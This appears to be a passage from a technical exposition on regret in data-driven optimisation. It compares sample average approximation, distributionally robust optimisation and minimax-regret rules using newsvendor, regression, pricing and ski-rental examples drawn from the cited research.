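The order of the arguments in KL(P̂, P) is essential, although much of the earlier literature used KL(P, P̂). Suppose a breakdown happens with probability 1% and the decision maker has 100 observations. There is a 37% chance that none includes a breakdown. The set based on KL(P, P̂) then contains only the distribution without breakdowns, so the predicted breakdown cost is zero however large the radius is. With n observations, the probability of this mistake is 0.99ⁿ, which falls roughly like e^(−0.01n). The set based on KL(P̂, P) with radius r = 0.05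 allows an unseen breakdown to have a probability of up to 1 − e^(−0.05), or 4.9%.

For small r, the KL rule adds about √(2r) times the standard deviation of the cost over the sample to the average cost. Suppose the shop's ten recorded values are the only possible demands, and r = 0.05. The rule orders 108 and predicts a cost of 40.1 (the approximation gives 38.8), while SAA orders 99 and predicts 29.0. In the worst distribution for an order of 108, a demand of 140 has probability 0.21 instead of 0.10. Unlike the type-1 Wasserstein ball, the KL ball changes the order as well as the prediction.

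"Optimal" in this theorem refers to the predicted cost, not the true one. If each of the ten values really has probability 1/10, a shop with unlimited data and r = 0.05 orders 108. It pays 30.8 per period, compared with 29.0 for the oracle, and predicts a cost of 40.1. The radius must stay fixed as data accumulate because it equals the required decay rate of the probability of disappointment, so the regret and the excess in the predicted cost are permanent. In return, the probability of disappointment goes to zero exponentially fast, which is far more reliability than most budgets need.

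The theorem is also about large n. It compares rules only by the exponent and leaves out slower-changing factors, which can be very large. At r = 0.05, e^(−rn) falls to 5% at 60 samples. The bound that Van Parys and colleagues prove for every finite n is (n + 1)^d · e^(−rn), which, with ten possible demands, doesn't fall to 5% until about 1,500 samples. The true probability may be much lower than this bound, but the theorem doesn't establish how much lower.

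A shop that wants a fixed reliability of 95% can let the radius shrink like 1/n, so that the added margin shrinks like 1/√n. Van Parys and colleagues note that Gupta and Lam had each studied such sets earlier. In that setting, KL and chi-squared sets with correctly scaled radii are both optimal, so the claim that one set is uniquely best depends on requiring exponentially small disappointment.

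## Does guarding against the worst distribution lower regret?

Guarding against the worst distribution often does not lower regret, because the distribution with the highest cost may be bad for every decision and so cause little regret. In some problems DRO has much lower regret than SAA, mainly when the cost has kinks or when the data come from a different distribution than the one in which the decision applies. A decision maker can also minimise the worst-case regret directly.

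### Cheap newspapers at a high price

The SAA order of 116.60 and the DRO order of 111.54 in the previous section come from an example in Fiechtner and Blanchet's *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization*. A newsvendor buys newspapers at 0.1 and sells them at 2, so a missed sale costs 1.9, an unsold copy costs 0.1, and the critical quantile is 0.95. Demand is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 10. The type-2 ball of radius 10 around the 1,000 samples includes the distributions in which every demand is 10 units higher, or 10 units lower, than in the data.

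DRO here maximises the lowest expected profit over the ball. Minimising the largest regret over the ball instead gives an order of 125.48. The last three columns of the table show the regret if demand is normal with standard deviation 10 and the mean given.

| Rule | Order | Lowest expected profit in the ball | Largest regret in the ball | Regret, mean 90 | Regret, mean 100 | Regret, mean 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
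| DRO | 111.54 | 167.57 | 8.79 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 4.62 |
| SAA | 116.60 | 167.36 | 6.04 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 1.65 |
| Lowest worst-case regret | 125.48 | 166.55 | 3.07 | 1.49 | 0.52 | 0.01 |

DRO earns 0.21 more than SAA under its worst distribution, but its largest regret is 2.75 higher. Fiechtner and Blanchet also compared the two orders under every normal distribution in the ball. SAA earned more in a large part of the ball, and its lead there was much bigger than DRO's elsewhere. For example, SAA earns 0.42 less than DRO if mean demand falls to 90 and 2.97 more if it rises to 110.

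Compared with DRO's order, the regret-minimising order lowers worst-case profit by 1.02 and the largest regret by 65%. It also earns 0.52 less than SAA's order if demand matches the data. All these differences are small next to the expected profit of about 188.

### Losses that no order can avoid

DRO orders less than SAA here because it looks at profit, and profit is lowest when demand is low. The profit from ordering x is

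1.9 · D − cost(x, D),

where cost(x, D) is the usual newsvendor cost. The first term is what the newsvendor would earn by ordering exactly the demand. No order can change it, but an adversary can, by lowering demand. DRO prepares for low demand and orders r/(2√q) less than SAA, which is 5.1 units with r = 10 and q = 0.95.

If the newsvendor applies DRO to the cost alone, the adversary raises demand instead, because a missed sale costs 19 times as much as an unsold copy. The type-2 ball then adds r(b − h)/(2√(bh)) = 20.6 units to the SAA order, by the same formula as for a single recorded demand in the previous section. The newsvendor therefore orders about 137 copies.

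Both calculations use the same shop, data and ball. SAA orders 116.60 in both, because the average of 1.9 · D over the data is the same for every order. Regret is also the same in both, because the term cancels when two orders are compared under the same distribution. Whether DRO orders more or less than SAA therefore depends on whether the objective includes that term.

### Minimising the worst-case regret

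Regret-based robust optimisation keeps the ambiguity set 𝒫 but replaces the cost with the regret:

minimise over x the maximum over P in 𝒫 of { E_P[cost(x, ξ)] − min over y of E_P[cost(y, ξ)] }.

Minimising the worst-case regret over distributions near the observed data is also called minimax regret optimisation or distributionally robust regret optimisation. Besbes and Mouchtaki's minimax policy also minimises a worst-case regret, but that regret is averaged over the data sets that a distribution could produce, whereas here the data are fixed.

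Researchers call this ex-ante regret, because the oracle chooses y knowing the distribution but not the outcome. Ex-post regret uses a stronger benchmark, in which each outcome is known in advance. For the newsvendor, the benchmark order equals demand and has no cost, so minimising the worst-case ex-post regret is the same as applying DRO to the cost and gives the order of 137.

In *Regret in the Newsvendor Model with Demand and Yield Randomness*, Chen and Xie (2020) trace the formal notion of regret to Savage in 1951. Several researchers applied it to the newsvendor problem in the 2000s. In *Regret in the Newsvendor Model with Partial Information*, Perakis and Roels (2008) derived the order quantities with the lowest worst-case regret when the seller knows only some features of demand, such as its mean, its variance, or that its distribution is symmetric or has a single peak. They present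 the method as robust but not conservative.

In the example of the ten recorded demands from the first section, suppose the shop knows only that mean demand is 90 and that demand lies between 62 and 140, with b = 3 and h = 1. The expected cost of any order is highest when demand is either 62 or 140, with probabilities 0.64 and 0.36. DRO chooses the best order against that distribution, which is 140, with a worst-case cost of 50. But if demand is always 90, the shop has 50 papers left over every time and the oracle's cost is zero, so DRO's regret is 50.

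The order with the lowest worst-case regret is 105.75. Two distributions determine it:

- If demand is always 90, the order leaves 15.75 units unsold, and the regret is 15.75.
- If demand is 62 with probability 0.6 and 132 with probability 0.4, the order costs 57.75 on average. The oracle orders 132 and pays 42, so the regret is again 15.75.

Raising the order would increase regret in the first case, and lowering it would increase regret in the second. SAA's order of 99 has a worst-case regret of 20.25, much closer to the minimum than DRO's 50.

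The benefit is smaller when the shop also knows the standard deviation. Zhu, Zhang and Ye (2006), in *Newsvendor Optimization with Limited Distribution Information*, tested a product with mean demand 900, standard deviation 122 and a critical quantile of 0.56. Scarf's order of 915 had a worst-case regret of 486, and the regret-minimising order of 912 had 463. They also object to measuring regret in absolute terms, since a regret of $100 may be half of the lowest possible cost and a regret of $200 only a tenth. Their own rule, which minimises relative regret, ordered 910 in the same test. Its cost was at most 30% above the oracle's, compared with 33% for Scarf's.

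Chen and Xie extended the regret approach to recorded data and to suppliers who deliver only part of an order. They use a type-∞ Wasserstein ball, in which each recorded value can move by at most r. If only demand is uncertain, checking two distributions is enough, one with every demand r higher and one with every demand r lower. For the cheap newspapers with r = 10, an order of 119.0 has a regret of 0.85 under both distributions. SAA's worst-case regret over this smaller ball is 1.65.

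### When the regret-minimising decision is SAA's

Suppose a producer makes x units at a cost of x²/2 and sells them at an uncertain price ξ per unit. The cost net of revenue is x²/2 − xξ, so the best output equals the mean price m, and the regret is (x − m)²/2. If the average recorded price is 10 and the ball has radius 2, the distributions in the ball have mean prices from 8 to 12.

DRO optimises for a mean price of 8 and makes 8 units. If the mean price is 12, its regret is 8. SAA makes 10 units and has a regret of at most 2. No other output has a lower worst-case regret, because moving away from 10 in either direction raises the regret at the opposite end of the price range. SAA has the lowest worst-case regret for any radius r below 10, while DRO makes r fewer units and has four times the worst-case regret.

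Fiechtner and Blanchet prove a general version of this pattern. If the cost is strictly convex in the decision and jointly quadratic in the decision and the uncertain quantity, SAA's decision minimises the worst-case regret over Wasserstein balls of type 2 or higher, for every radius.

For other smooth costs, they prove a similar result for small radii, provided that SAA has a unique best decision. As the radius goes to zero, the distance between DRO's decision and SAA's typically shrinks in proportion to the radius, while the distance between the regret-minimising decision and SAA's shrinks faster than the radius. As with the producer, the adversary can, to first order, pull the optimum equally far in opposite directions, so moving away from SAA's decision lowers the regret on one side and raises it on the other.

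If several decisions are equally good under SAA, minimising worst-case regret selects among them. For example, in a regression with too little data to determine the coefficients and a limit on their overall size, it selects the best-fitting solution whose coefficients have the smallest overall size.

These theorems do not cover the newsvendor example, because its cost has a kink and its radius is large. In that example, the order that minimises worst-case regret rises with the radius, while DRO's order falls. Some researchers worry that regret-based rules can become more optimistic as uncertainty grows. Fiechtner and Blanchet reply that this is appropriate when missed sales cost far more than leftovers. In their experiments with a higher purchase price, the regret-minimising order can fall as the radius grows.

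Regret-based optimisation is also harder to compute than DRO. The adversary chooses both a distribution and a competing decision, and the best choice of each depends on the other. Fiechtner and Blanchet prove that computing the worst-case regret of a single decision is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every instance. This is true even for a type-1 ball and a cost that is the maximum of several linear functions, for which the worst-case cost is easy to compute. They give a fast algorithm for the one-product newsvendor problem. For larger problems they propose a convex approximation, which overstates the regret by at most twice the radius times the steepest slope of the cost.

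### Where a variance penalty beats SAA

DRO can have lower regret than SAA when the best decision has a nearly constant cost. *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2016) uses a chi-squared ball around the data with radius ρ/n, where a larger ρ gives more confidence. Like the small KL ball in the previous section, this ball adds a multiple of the standard deviation of the cost to the sample average. For bounded costs, the added term is about √(2ρ · V(x)/n), where V(x) is the variance of the cost of decision x in the data. Adding this term to SAA directly usually makes the problem non-convex and hard to solve, but the DRO version stays convex if the cost is convex in the decision.

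They prove that, with high probability, the true expected cost of the DRO decision is at most

min over x of { E[cost(x, ξ)] + 2√(2ρ · Var(cost(x, ξ))/n) } + Cρ/n,

where C depends on the range of the cost. The minimum is no larger than the value at the oracle's decision x*, so the regret is at most

2√(2ρ · Var(cost(x*, ξ))/n) + Cρ/n.

If the oracle's cost hardly varies, only the second term is left, and the regret shrinks almost like 1/n. For most newsvendors the first term is large. In the shop with normal demand and a year of weekly sales, that term is about 14.5 even with ρ = 3, while SAA's expected regret is 0.5.

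Duchi and Namkoong construct a problem in which the bound does help. The uncertain quantity ξ is 0 with probability δ and otherwise 1 or −1 with equal probability. A decision x between −1 and 1 has loss |x − ξ| − |ξ|. The oracle chooses the median, x = 0, whose loss is always 0, and any other decision has regret δ · |x|. They set δ = 1/√n, so zeros become rarer as the sample size n grows.

SAA chooses the sample median, which is 1 or −1 whenever more than half of the samples have that value. With 100 samples this happens about 27% of the time, and the regret is then 0.1. The chance approaches 32% as n grows, so SAA's expected regret shrinks only like 1/√n.

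DRO with ρ = 3 · log n has regret of at most 45 · log n/n with probability at least 1 − 4/n. This bound falls below 1/√n only when n reaches about 330,000, but DRO does much better than its bound. The cost of x = 1 is either 1 or −1, while x = 0 has no variance and no penalty. With 100 samples, DRO chooses x = 1 only if at least 74 samples equal 1, which practically never happens, so its regret is essentially zero.

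This is consistent with Lam's theorem that small changes to SAA cannot improve its leading regret. The theorem assumes that the expected cost is smooth at the best decision, but here it is δ · |x|, which has a kink at 0. Lam also keeps the distribution fixed as n grows. For any fixed δ, the chance that SAA makes a mistake falls exponentially with n, so DRO's advantage soon disappears.

The bound depends on the choice of cost function, as it did for the newsvendor. Subtracting |ξ| changes neither SAA's decision nor the regret of any decision, but it makes the oracle's cost constant. Without the subtraction, the cost would be |x − ξ|, its variance at x = 0 would be about 1/√n, and the bound would shrink only like n^(−3/4), apart from logarithmic factors.

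DRO's caution also raises regret when the safe decision is wrong. Suppose ξ is 1 with probability 0.7 and −1 with probability 0.3, so the oracle decision is x = 1. With 100 samples and the same ρ, SAA almost always chooses 1, but DRO chooses 0 about 78% of the time. DRO's expected regret is 0.31, over ten times SAA's expected regret of 0.027 in the first problem. This agrees with Chen and Ma's lower bound, which shows that no policy can improve on SAA's worst-case rate when the distribution may have gaps. Duchi and Namkoong call their own example contrived. They also prove that in smooth problems DRO keeps SAA's fast rates but adds a bias of order √(ρ/n) to the decision. Lam's theorem implies that a bias of this size raises the leading term of the regret.

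### Linear regression with shifted data

In *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression*, Nietert and Kuhn (2026) compare SAA, DRO and two alternatives when the data come from a slightly wrong distribution. An analyst predicts m outputs from p inputs with a coefficient matrix A, and the loss is the squared prediction error summed over the outputs. The analyst sees a source distribution, but regret is measured under a target distribution within type-2 Wasserstein distance ε of it.

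The difficulty of the problem depends on a condition number κ. For one input and one output, both with mean zero, it is

κ = 1 + a² + (noise variance)/(input variance),

where a is the best slope. With more inputs, the least variable combination of them takes the place of the single input. When ε is small, the lowest possible worst-case regret is about κε². SAA and DRO both reach it up to a constant factor if ε is at most a quarter of the standard deviation of that least variable combination.

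With a larger ε, SAA's regret can be arbitrarily large. Suppose the true output is always 0, the input has standard deviation 0.5, and ε = 1. An adversary can shrink the input's standard deviation to 0.01 and make the output 80 times the input. SAA then fits a slope of 80, and its regret under the target distribution is 80² · 0.25 = 1,600. Shrinking the input further while keeping the output's standard deviation fixed raises the regret without limit, although κ is only 1.

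This is compatible with the result that SAA minimises worst-case regret for quadratic costs, because the squared prediction error is not a quadratic function of the slope and the uncertain input together. The prediction error contains their product, which is then squared.

For a single output, DRO minimises

(√L(a) + ε√(1 + a²))²,

where L(a) is the average squared error in the data. The second term penalises steep slopes, so DRO picks a slope of about 0.01 in the example and has almost no regret. Nietert and Kuhn prove that DRO attains the minimax rate κε² for every ε if the noise has a low effective rank, which is the total noise variance divided by the largest noise variance in any one direction. A problem with one output always meets this condition.

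If many outputs are about equally noisy, DRO can do worse. For κ of at least 2, its worst-case regret exceeds the minimax rate by a factor of about

√min(p, m) + √(m/κ).

One of their experiments shows why. It has equal numbers of inputs and outputs, for example 200 of each, and ε = 1. Each output equals the matching input plus noise of variance 1, except for the first output, which has no noise, so κ is 3. The adversary multiplies the first input by 200^(−1/4), or about 0.27. If the analyst knows the source distribution exactly, SAA gives this input a coefficient of 3.76 instead of 1 and has a regret of 7.6.

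DRO also uses 3.76, and its regret is about 8.1. The adversary can raise the total cost most by attacking the 199 noisy outputs, so the inflated coefficient on the noiseless output adds nothing to the worst-case cost. Like the lost profit from low demand in the newsvendor problem, the noise is a cost that no prediction can avoid, so it cancels out of the regret, but it still changes what DRO guards against.

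Two alternatives attain the rate κε² for every ε. One is regret-based robust optimisation, for which Nietert and Kuhn found an exact convex formulation, so the NP-hardness result does not stand in the way here. The other is spectral-norm regularisation, which minimises

average squared error + ε² · ‖A‖².

Here ‖A‖ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix A can lengthen an input vector. With one output, this is ridge regression. In the example with 200 outputs, an inflated coefficient raises the penalty even if its output has no noise. The method therefore sets all 200 coefficients to 0.996, and its regret is about 0.003.

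In simulations with 20 to 400 inputs and outputs in total, DRO's regret grew like the square root of the dimension, while the regret of the two alternatives did not grow with dimension. Nietert and Kuhn caution that such gaps may not appear in every problem. At the largest dimension, spectral-norm regularisation did best when the analyst's radius was smaller than the true shift, and regret-based optimisation did best for most larger radii. When the radius was far too large, SAA had the lowest regret.

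## What if the future differs from the past data?

If future demand comes from a different distribution than the recorded demands, some regret remains however much data the shop collects. The amount depends on the decision and the kind of change. For the newsvendor, SAA's regret is at most proportional to the size of the change. A seller who uses SAA to set a price can lose all revenue after a tiny change in what buyers are willing to pay, but a small price cut prevents this.

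### Past samples from slightly different distributions

Besbes, Ma and Mouchtaki (2022), in *Beyond IID*, drop the assumption that all samples come from the distribution that the decision will face. Call that future distribution F. Each past sample ξᵢ is an independent draw from its own distribution Fᵢ, and the decision maker knows only that

d(Fᵢ, F) ≤ ε for every i,

where d is a distance between distributions. With ε = 0, this is the usual setting. They have in mind past data that depended on things nobody recorded, such as a competitor's promotion, so that an analyst cannot correct for them.

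An adversary picks F and all the Fᵢ to make the regret under F as large as possible. Besbes and colleagues study the limit of many samples, where regret comes only from the difference between past and future. They also assume the decision maker can work out what any decision would have cost on each past observation. A shop that records sales but not demand can't do this for days when it sold out.

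Suppose the shop from earlier sections (b = 3, h = 1) has unlimited records of normal demand with mean 90 and standard deviation 21, but future demand has mean 95. SAA orders 104.2 instead of the optimal 109.2, which adds about 0.8 to the cost per period. If demand doesn't change, SAA's regret with n samples is about 24.8/n, so after 31 observations the change in demand costs more than the sampling error. *Asymptotic Optimality in Data-Driven Decision Making* (2025) simulated a newsvendor whose data came from several slightly different sources. The average regret of the plug-in decision, which treats the estimated distribution as the true one, levelled off well above zero.

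The results depend on whether the decision maker uses the type-1 Wasserstein distance from earlier sections or one of two others:

- The Kolmogorov distance is the largest vertical gap between two cumulative distribution functions.
- The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

Under the Kolmogorov and total variation distances, ε is a probability, and a share ε of the outcomes may change by any amount. Under the Wasserstein distance, ε is in the units of the outcome, such as units of demand, and all outcomes may change a little or a few may change a lot. If outcomes lie between 0 and M, a Kolmogorov distance of ε implies a Wasserstein distance of at most Mε. But a small Wasserstein distance does not imply a small Kolmogorov distance. If every buyer's value for a product falls from 100 to 99.99, the Wasserstein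 distance is 0.01 but the Kolmogorov distance is 1, the largest possible.

The total variation distance is never smaller than the Kolmogorov distance, so any upper bound on regret for shifts of up to ε in Kolmogorov distance also holds for shifts of up to ε in total variation. The worst cases below for the Kolmogorov distance move a probability of ε from one value to another. Their total variation distance is also ε, so they are equally bad under that measure.

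### Replacing many past distributions with one

An adversary who can choose a different distribution for every sample is hard to analyse. Besbes and colleagues prove that, for large n, it is enough to consider an adversary who chooses a single past distribution G. This holds for any policy whose decision depends only on the empirical distribution and not on the number of samples, as SAA's does. If x(G) is the decision that the policy makes when it sees G exactly, its worst-case regret is at most

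the maximum over F and G with d(F, G) ≤ ε of { E_F[cost(x(G), ξ)] − min over y of E_F[cost(y, ξ)] }.

The proof relies on the empirical distribution approaching the average of the Fᵢ as n grows. Each Fᵢ is within ε of F, and for the Kolmogorov and Wasserstein distances, so is their average. The policy's data therefore look as if they all came from one distribution in the ball.

This shortcut doesn't work for small samples. Besbes and colleagues give a problem with two samples in which the adversary does strictly more damage by drawing them from two different distributions.

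The simplified problem is a robust regret problem, so regret-based robust optimisation (described in the previous section) has the lowest possible worst-case regret for large n. Because its solution can be hard to compute, it is useful to know when SAA is good enough.

### A test for SAA

Suppose that replacing G with F changes the expected cost of every decision by at most Δ. Under G, the expected cost of SAA's decision is no higher than that of the oracle's. Switching to F can raise the cost of SAA's decision by at most Δ and lower the cost of the oracle's by at most Δ, so SAA's regret under F is at most 2Δ.

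To find Δ, Besbes and colleagues use the fact that each distance corresponds to a class of functions. The distance between F and G is the largest difference between E_F[f(ξ)] and E_G[f(ξ)] over all f in the class. For the Wasserstein distance, the class contains all functions with a slope of at most 1. For the Kolmogorov distance, it contains all functions whose total variation, the sum of all rises and falls, is at most 1.

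The test is whether functions from the class can approximate the cost of each decision, seen as a function of ξ. Suppose a weighted sum of such functions is within τ of the cost everywhere, and the absolute values of the weights add up to λ. Then

Δ ≤ λε + 2τ.

Besbes and colleagues call the smallest possible λ the approximation parameter. If the cost has slope at most L, it is L times a function in the Wasserstein class. Then λ is at most L and τ is zero, so SAA's regret is at most 2Lε. If the cost has total variation at most V, SAA's regret under the Kolmogorov distance is at most 2Vε.

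They apply the test to three problems. In the newsvendor problem, M is the largest possible demand. In the pricing problem, a seller sets a price p, and a buyer pays it if the product is worth at least p to them. M is the highest value any buyer can place on the product. In the ski-rental problem, a skier who doesn't know how long a trip will last can rent skis for 1 per day or buy them for B. The skier decides how many days to rent before buying, and M is the length of the longest possible trip.

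The newsvendor cost's slope is at most the larger of b and h, so it passes the test for every distance. The revenue from a price p jumps from 0 to p when the buyer's value reaches p. Its total variation is p, so it passes under the Kolmogorov distance. It fails under the Wasserstein distance, because no continuous function can approximate a jump everywhere with an error below half the jump's height. The ski-rental cost also jumps, by B, when a trip outlasts the rental period.

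The table gives the order of the worst-case regret, leaving out constants and treating b and h as fixed.

| Problem | SAA, Kolmogorov or total variation | Best policy, Kolmogorov or total variation | SAA, Wasserstein | Best policy, Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsvendor | Mε | Mε | ε | ε |
| Pricing | Mε | Mε | M | √(Mε) |
| Ski rental | Mε | Bε, up to a logarithmic factor | B | √(Bε) |

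The test is better at showing that SAA is safe than that it is unsafe. If λ is infinite, Besbes and colleagues prove only that the largest change in expected cost shrinks more slowly than ε. They find SAA's failures by constructing examples, and leave open whether SAA always needs a small λ to do well. Passing the test also doesn't mean that SAA is the best policy, as ski rental under the Kolmogorov distance shows.

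### The newsvendor

For the newsvendor, Besbes and colleagues show that SAA's worst-case regret under the Wasserstein distance is at most 2ε times the larger of b and h. They also prove that no policy can guarantee regret below (b + h)ε/2. With b = 3 and h = 1, the upper bound is 6ε and the lower bound is 2ε.

SAA's exact worst case follows from the area formula in the second section, where regret is b + h times the area between F and the line at height q. Suppose SAA's order is too high. Between the best order and SAA's, F is at or above q and the past distribution G is below q, so the gap between F and q is smaller than the gap between F and G. For a single uncertain quantity, the whole area between F and G equals their Wasserstein distance, so regret is at most (b + h)ε, or 4ε for the shop. The same argument works if SAA's order is too low. Under the Kolmogorov distance, the area has height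 at most ε and width at most M, so regret is at most (b + h)Mε.

The adversary can reach this limit of 4ε. Suppose demand is either 0 or 250, and in the past it was 0 with probability just under 0.75. With enough data, SAA orders 250. If the probability of zero demand rises to 0.754 in the future, the best order is 0 and SAA's regret is 4. The distance between the past and future distributions is 0.004 · 250 = 1, so the regret equals 4ε.

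A shop that orders 125 has a regret of 2 in that case. It also has a regret of 2 if the probability of zero demand falls to 0.746 instead, which is equally consistent with the data. No order has an average regret below 2 over the two cases. So hedging can halve SAA's worst-case regret, but it can't make the regret shrink faster as ε falls.

The worst-case regret is much larger than the regret from an ordinary change in demand. In the earlier example, regret was 0.8 when mean demand rose by 5 units, while the limit for ε = 5 is 20.

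If demand has no upper limit, DRO with a type-1 Wasserstein ball gives the same order quantity as SAA, so it offers no extra protection here.

### A price that sells nothing

Suppose every past buyer valued a product at exactly 100. SAA sets a price of 100, the highest price at which all of them would have bought. If future buyers value the product at 99.99, nobody buys and the seller earns nothing, while the oracle earns 99.99 per buyer.

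The Wasserstein distance between past and future is 0.01, and it could be 0.0001 with almost the same result. More data doesn't help, because every sample is 100. Besbes and colleagues conclude that SAA's worst-case regret is M, the largest possible, for every ε above zero. SAA can also fail at pricing when the distribution doesn't change but rare buyers have very high values, though this example has no such buyers.

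Under the Kolmogorov distance, this example would need ε = 1. A smaller ε limits the share of buyers who can drop out at any given price. The expected revenue from a price then changes by at most Mε, so SAA's regret is at most 2Mε. No policy can guarantee regret below Mε/2. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, these bounds are 2 and 0.5.

### How much to cut the price

The seller can protect against small drops in buyers' values by charging slightly less than SAA's price. Cutting the price by δ never loses a sale and lowers revenue by at most δ per buyer, whereas a price slightly above what buyers will pay can lose every sale.

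Suppose SAA's price is p and the seller charges p − δ. Someone who would have bought at p in the past will refuse only if their value falls by more than δ. If the average change in value is at most ε, at most a share ε/δ of buyers can have a change that large. Each lost sale costs at most M, so the seller's future revenue falls short of the best past revenue by at most

δ + Mε/δ.

This is smallest at δ = √(Mε), where it equals 2√(Mε).

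Regret compares the seller with the future oracle, who may earn more than anyone could have earned in the past. The same argument in reverse limits this difference to 2√(Mε). The future oracle's price, lowered by √(Mε) and offered to past buyers, would have earned at most 2√(Mε) less than the future oracle earns, and the best past price would have earned at least as much as this lowered price. The total regret is therefore at most 4√(Mε).

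With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, the seller cuts the price by √(100 · 0.01) = 1. The cut costs at most 1 per buyer. At most 1% of buyers drop out, which also costs at most 1 per buyer. Including the future oracle's possible gain, regret is at most 4, compared with almost 100 for SAA.

The next table gives the regret of different price cuts when all past buyers valued the product at 100 and ε = 0.01.

| Price | Worst change for this price | Regret |
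|---|---|---|
| 100 | All values fall to 99.99 | 99.99 |
| 99.9 | 10% of values fall to just below 99.9 | 9.99 |
| 99.5 | 2% of values fall to just below 99.5 | 1.99 |
| 99 | No change | 1.00 |
| 98 | No change | 2.00 |
| 90 | No change | 10.00 |

No policy's regret can shrink faster than √(Mε). Besbes and colleagues prove this with a history in which all buyers valued the product at M/2, which is 50 in the example. In the future, either nothing changes or 2% of buyers value it at 49.5. A price of 50 has a regret of 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, while a price of 49.5 has a regret of 0.5 in the first and 0 in the second. Since the past data are the same in both cases, every policy's regret averages at least 0.25 across the two, which is √(Mε)/4.

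DRO finds the price cut on its own. If every past buyer had value v, the lowest revenue from a price of v − δ over the Wasserstein ball is

(v − δ) · (1 − ε/δ) = v − δ − vε/δ + ε,

and this is highest at δ = √(vε). For v = 100 the DRO price is 99. Besbes and colleagues prove more generally that DRO is rate-optimal for this problem, if the seller may also choose prices at random. According to their theorem, DRO's worst-case regret exceeds the best possible by at most the largest difference in the oracle's result between two distributions up to 2ε apart. In pricing, that difference is also of order √(Mε).

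### Protecting against both kinds of change

The price cut that helps against Wasserstein changes only loses revenue when SAA's price was already safe. Feng (2026), in *Safety-Performance Frontiers in Data-Driven Monopoly Pricing*, asks how well a seller can protect against Wasserstein changes while limiting regret under Kolmogorov changes. Feng measures values on a scale from 0 to 1 and uses the same ε for both distances, so on a scale from 0 to 100, a Wasserstein radius of 0.01 is paired with a Kolmogorov radius of 0.0001. SAA's regret under Kolmogorov changes this small is at most 0.02. Cutting the price by t raises this bound by t, so a cut of 1 raises it to 1.02.

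In one of Feng's examples, on the 0 to 100 scale, 49% of past buyers have a value of 50 and 51% have a value of 100. In the future, either these values stay the same or those of 2% of buyers drop from 100 to 99.5.

| Price | Revenue if nothing changes | Revenue if 2% of values fall to 99.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.00 | 49.00 |
| 99.5 | 50.75 | 50.75 |

The drop is within the Wasserstein radius of 0.01, so a seller who worries about such changes should charge 99.5. This costs about 0.26 if nothing changes, which is more than ten times the limit on SAA's regret under the Kolmogorov distance. The past data is the same in both futures, so the seller cannot learn from any amount of it which price is right.

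Choosing the cut at random between 0 and t reduces the average cut to t/2 and leaves the limit on the share of lost sales at ε/t. With the best t, this improves the guarantee under Wasserstein changes from 4√(Mε) to about 3.4√(Mε).

For SAA to fail completely, many future buyers must also have nearly the same value. Feng studies futures in which every interval of length u contains at most a share 5u^α of buyers, for some α between 0 and 1. A small change in values can then move only a few buyers across any price. SAA's regret under the Wasserstein distance is at most of order ε^(α/(1+α)), which goes to zero with ε. For α = 1/2 this is ε^(1/3), and as α approaches 1 it approaches the √ε rate of the price cut.

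For such futures, Feng also works out how much a seller can reduce Wasserstein regret by accepting more regret under Kolmogorov changes. Once the accepted regret c is large enough to allow a useful price cut, the best possible Wasserstein regret falls like ε/c. It stops improving when c reaches about √ε, because the Wasserstein regret is then also of order √ε. Keeping Kolmogorov regret within a fixed multiple of ε raises the lowest achievable Wasserstein regret by an amount of order √ε, even if the density of future values has a ceiling, as long as the ceiling isn't too low.

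### Ski rental

Suppose skis cost 100 to buy and 1 a day to rent. Three quarters of past trips lasted 50 days, and the rest lasted 1,000. SAA's plan is to rent for 50 days and then buy, which costs 75 on average because only skiers on the long trips buy. If the shorter trips instead last 51 days, every skier buys after day 50 and pays 150. Renting for one more day before buying would have cost 76 on average, so SAA's regret is 74.

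The regret stays close to 75 even if the trips become only a minute longer. Besbes and colleagues prove that SAA's worst-case regret under the Wasserstein distance is at least B/2 for small ε, and at most 2(B + ε). The regret is limited because SAA's mistake here is an unnecessary purchase, which costs at most B.

The repair is to rent for longer than SAA suggests. Each extra day of waiting costs at most 1. A trip that used to end before SAA's purchase day leads to a purchase only if it has become longer by more than the extra waiting time δ. At most a share ε/δ of trips can do that, and each such purchase costs at most B. The longer trips also add up to ε in rent. The total is at most

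δ + Bε/δ + ε,

and the best δ is √(Bε). With ε = 1 the skier waits 10 more days and buys after day 60. In the example, the regret is 2.25 if the shorter trips last 51 days and 2.5 if nothing changes. In general, the worst-case regret is at most 4√(Bε) + 2ε, and no policy can do better than √(Bε)/4.

A seller sets a price below the one SAA gives, because charging slightly too little loses little revenue. A skier deciding how long to rent before buying skis rents for longer than the time SAA gives, because renting for slightly too long adds little cost.

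Under the Kolmogorov and total variation distances, SAA can do badly in ski rental because it may never buy. Suppose that on each day a trip ends with probability just over 1/B. The expected remaining rent is always slightly below B, so with enough data SAA rents for ever. If a share ε of all trips now last M days instead of one, the skier pays about Mε more on average. Buying on the first day would still cost B, so SAA's regret is about Mε. This goes to zero with ε, but it can be very large if M is large, as it is for a machine that someone might need for years.

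Diakonikolas and colleagues proposed in 2021 to limit this loss by setting a latest purchase day C. If SAA would buy later than day C, then at most a fraction e^(−C/B) of past trips lasted beyond C, because otherwise buying earlier would have been cheaper. The cap therefore raises the average cost on past data by at most B · e^(−C/B). It also prevents an unexpectedly long trip from costing more than C + B. With C = B · log(1/ε), the regret is of order Bε · log(1/ε), whatever M is. For B = 100, M = 5,000 and ε = 0.005, the latest purchase day is day 530, and the cap reduces the worst-case regret from at least 25 to less than 5.

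### Not knowing the size of the change

SAA doesn't use ε, but the price cut and the longer rental period both depend on it. Suppose the seller in the first pricing example cuts the price by 1, which is right for ε = 0.01, but ε is really 1. Almost every buyer's value can then fall to just below 99, so the regret can be almost 99. The right cut would have been 10, with a regret of at most 10. If the seller cuts the price by 10 when ε is only 0.01, the regret is 10 instead of 1. In this example, underestimating ε leads to much more regret than overestimating it.

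The seller also has to know which kind of change to expect. Besbes and colleagues leave open how well a policy can do when the seller doesn't know ε or the distance. Past data may not reveal what change to expect, since a history in which every buyer has a value of 100 is consistent with any ε.

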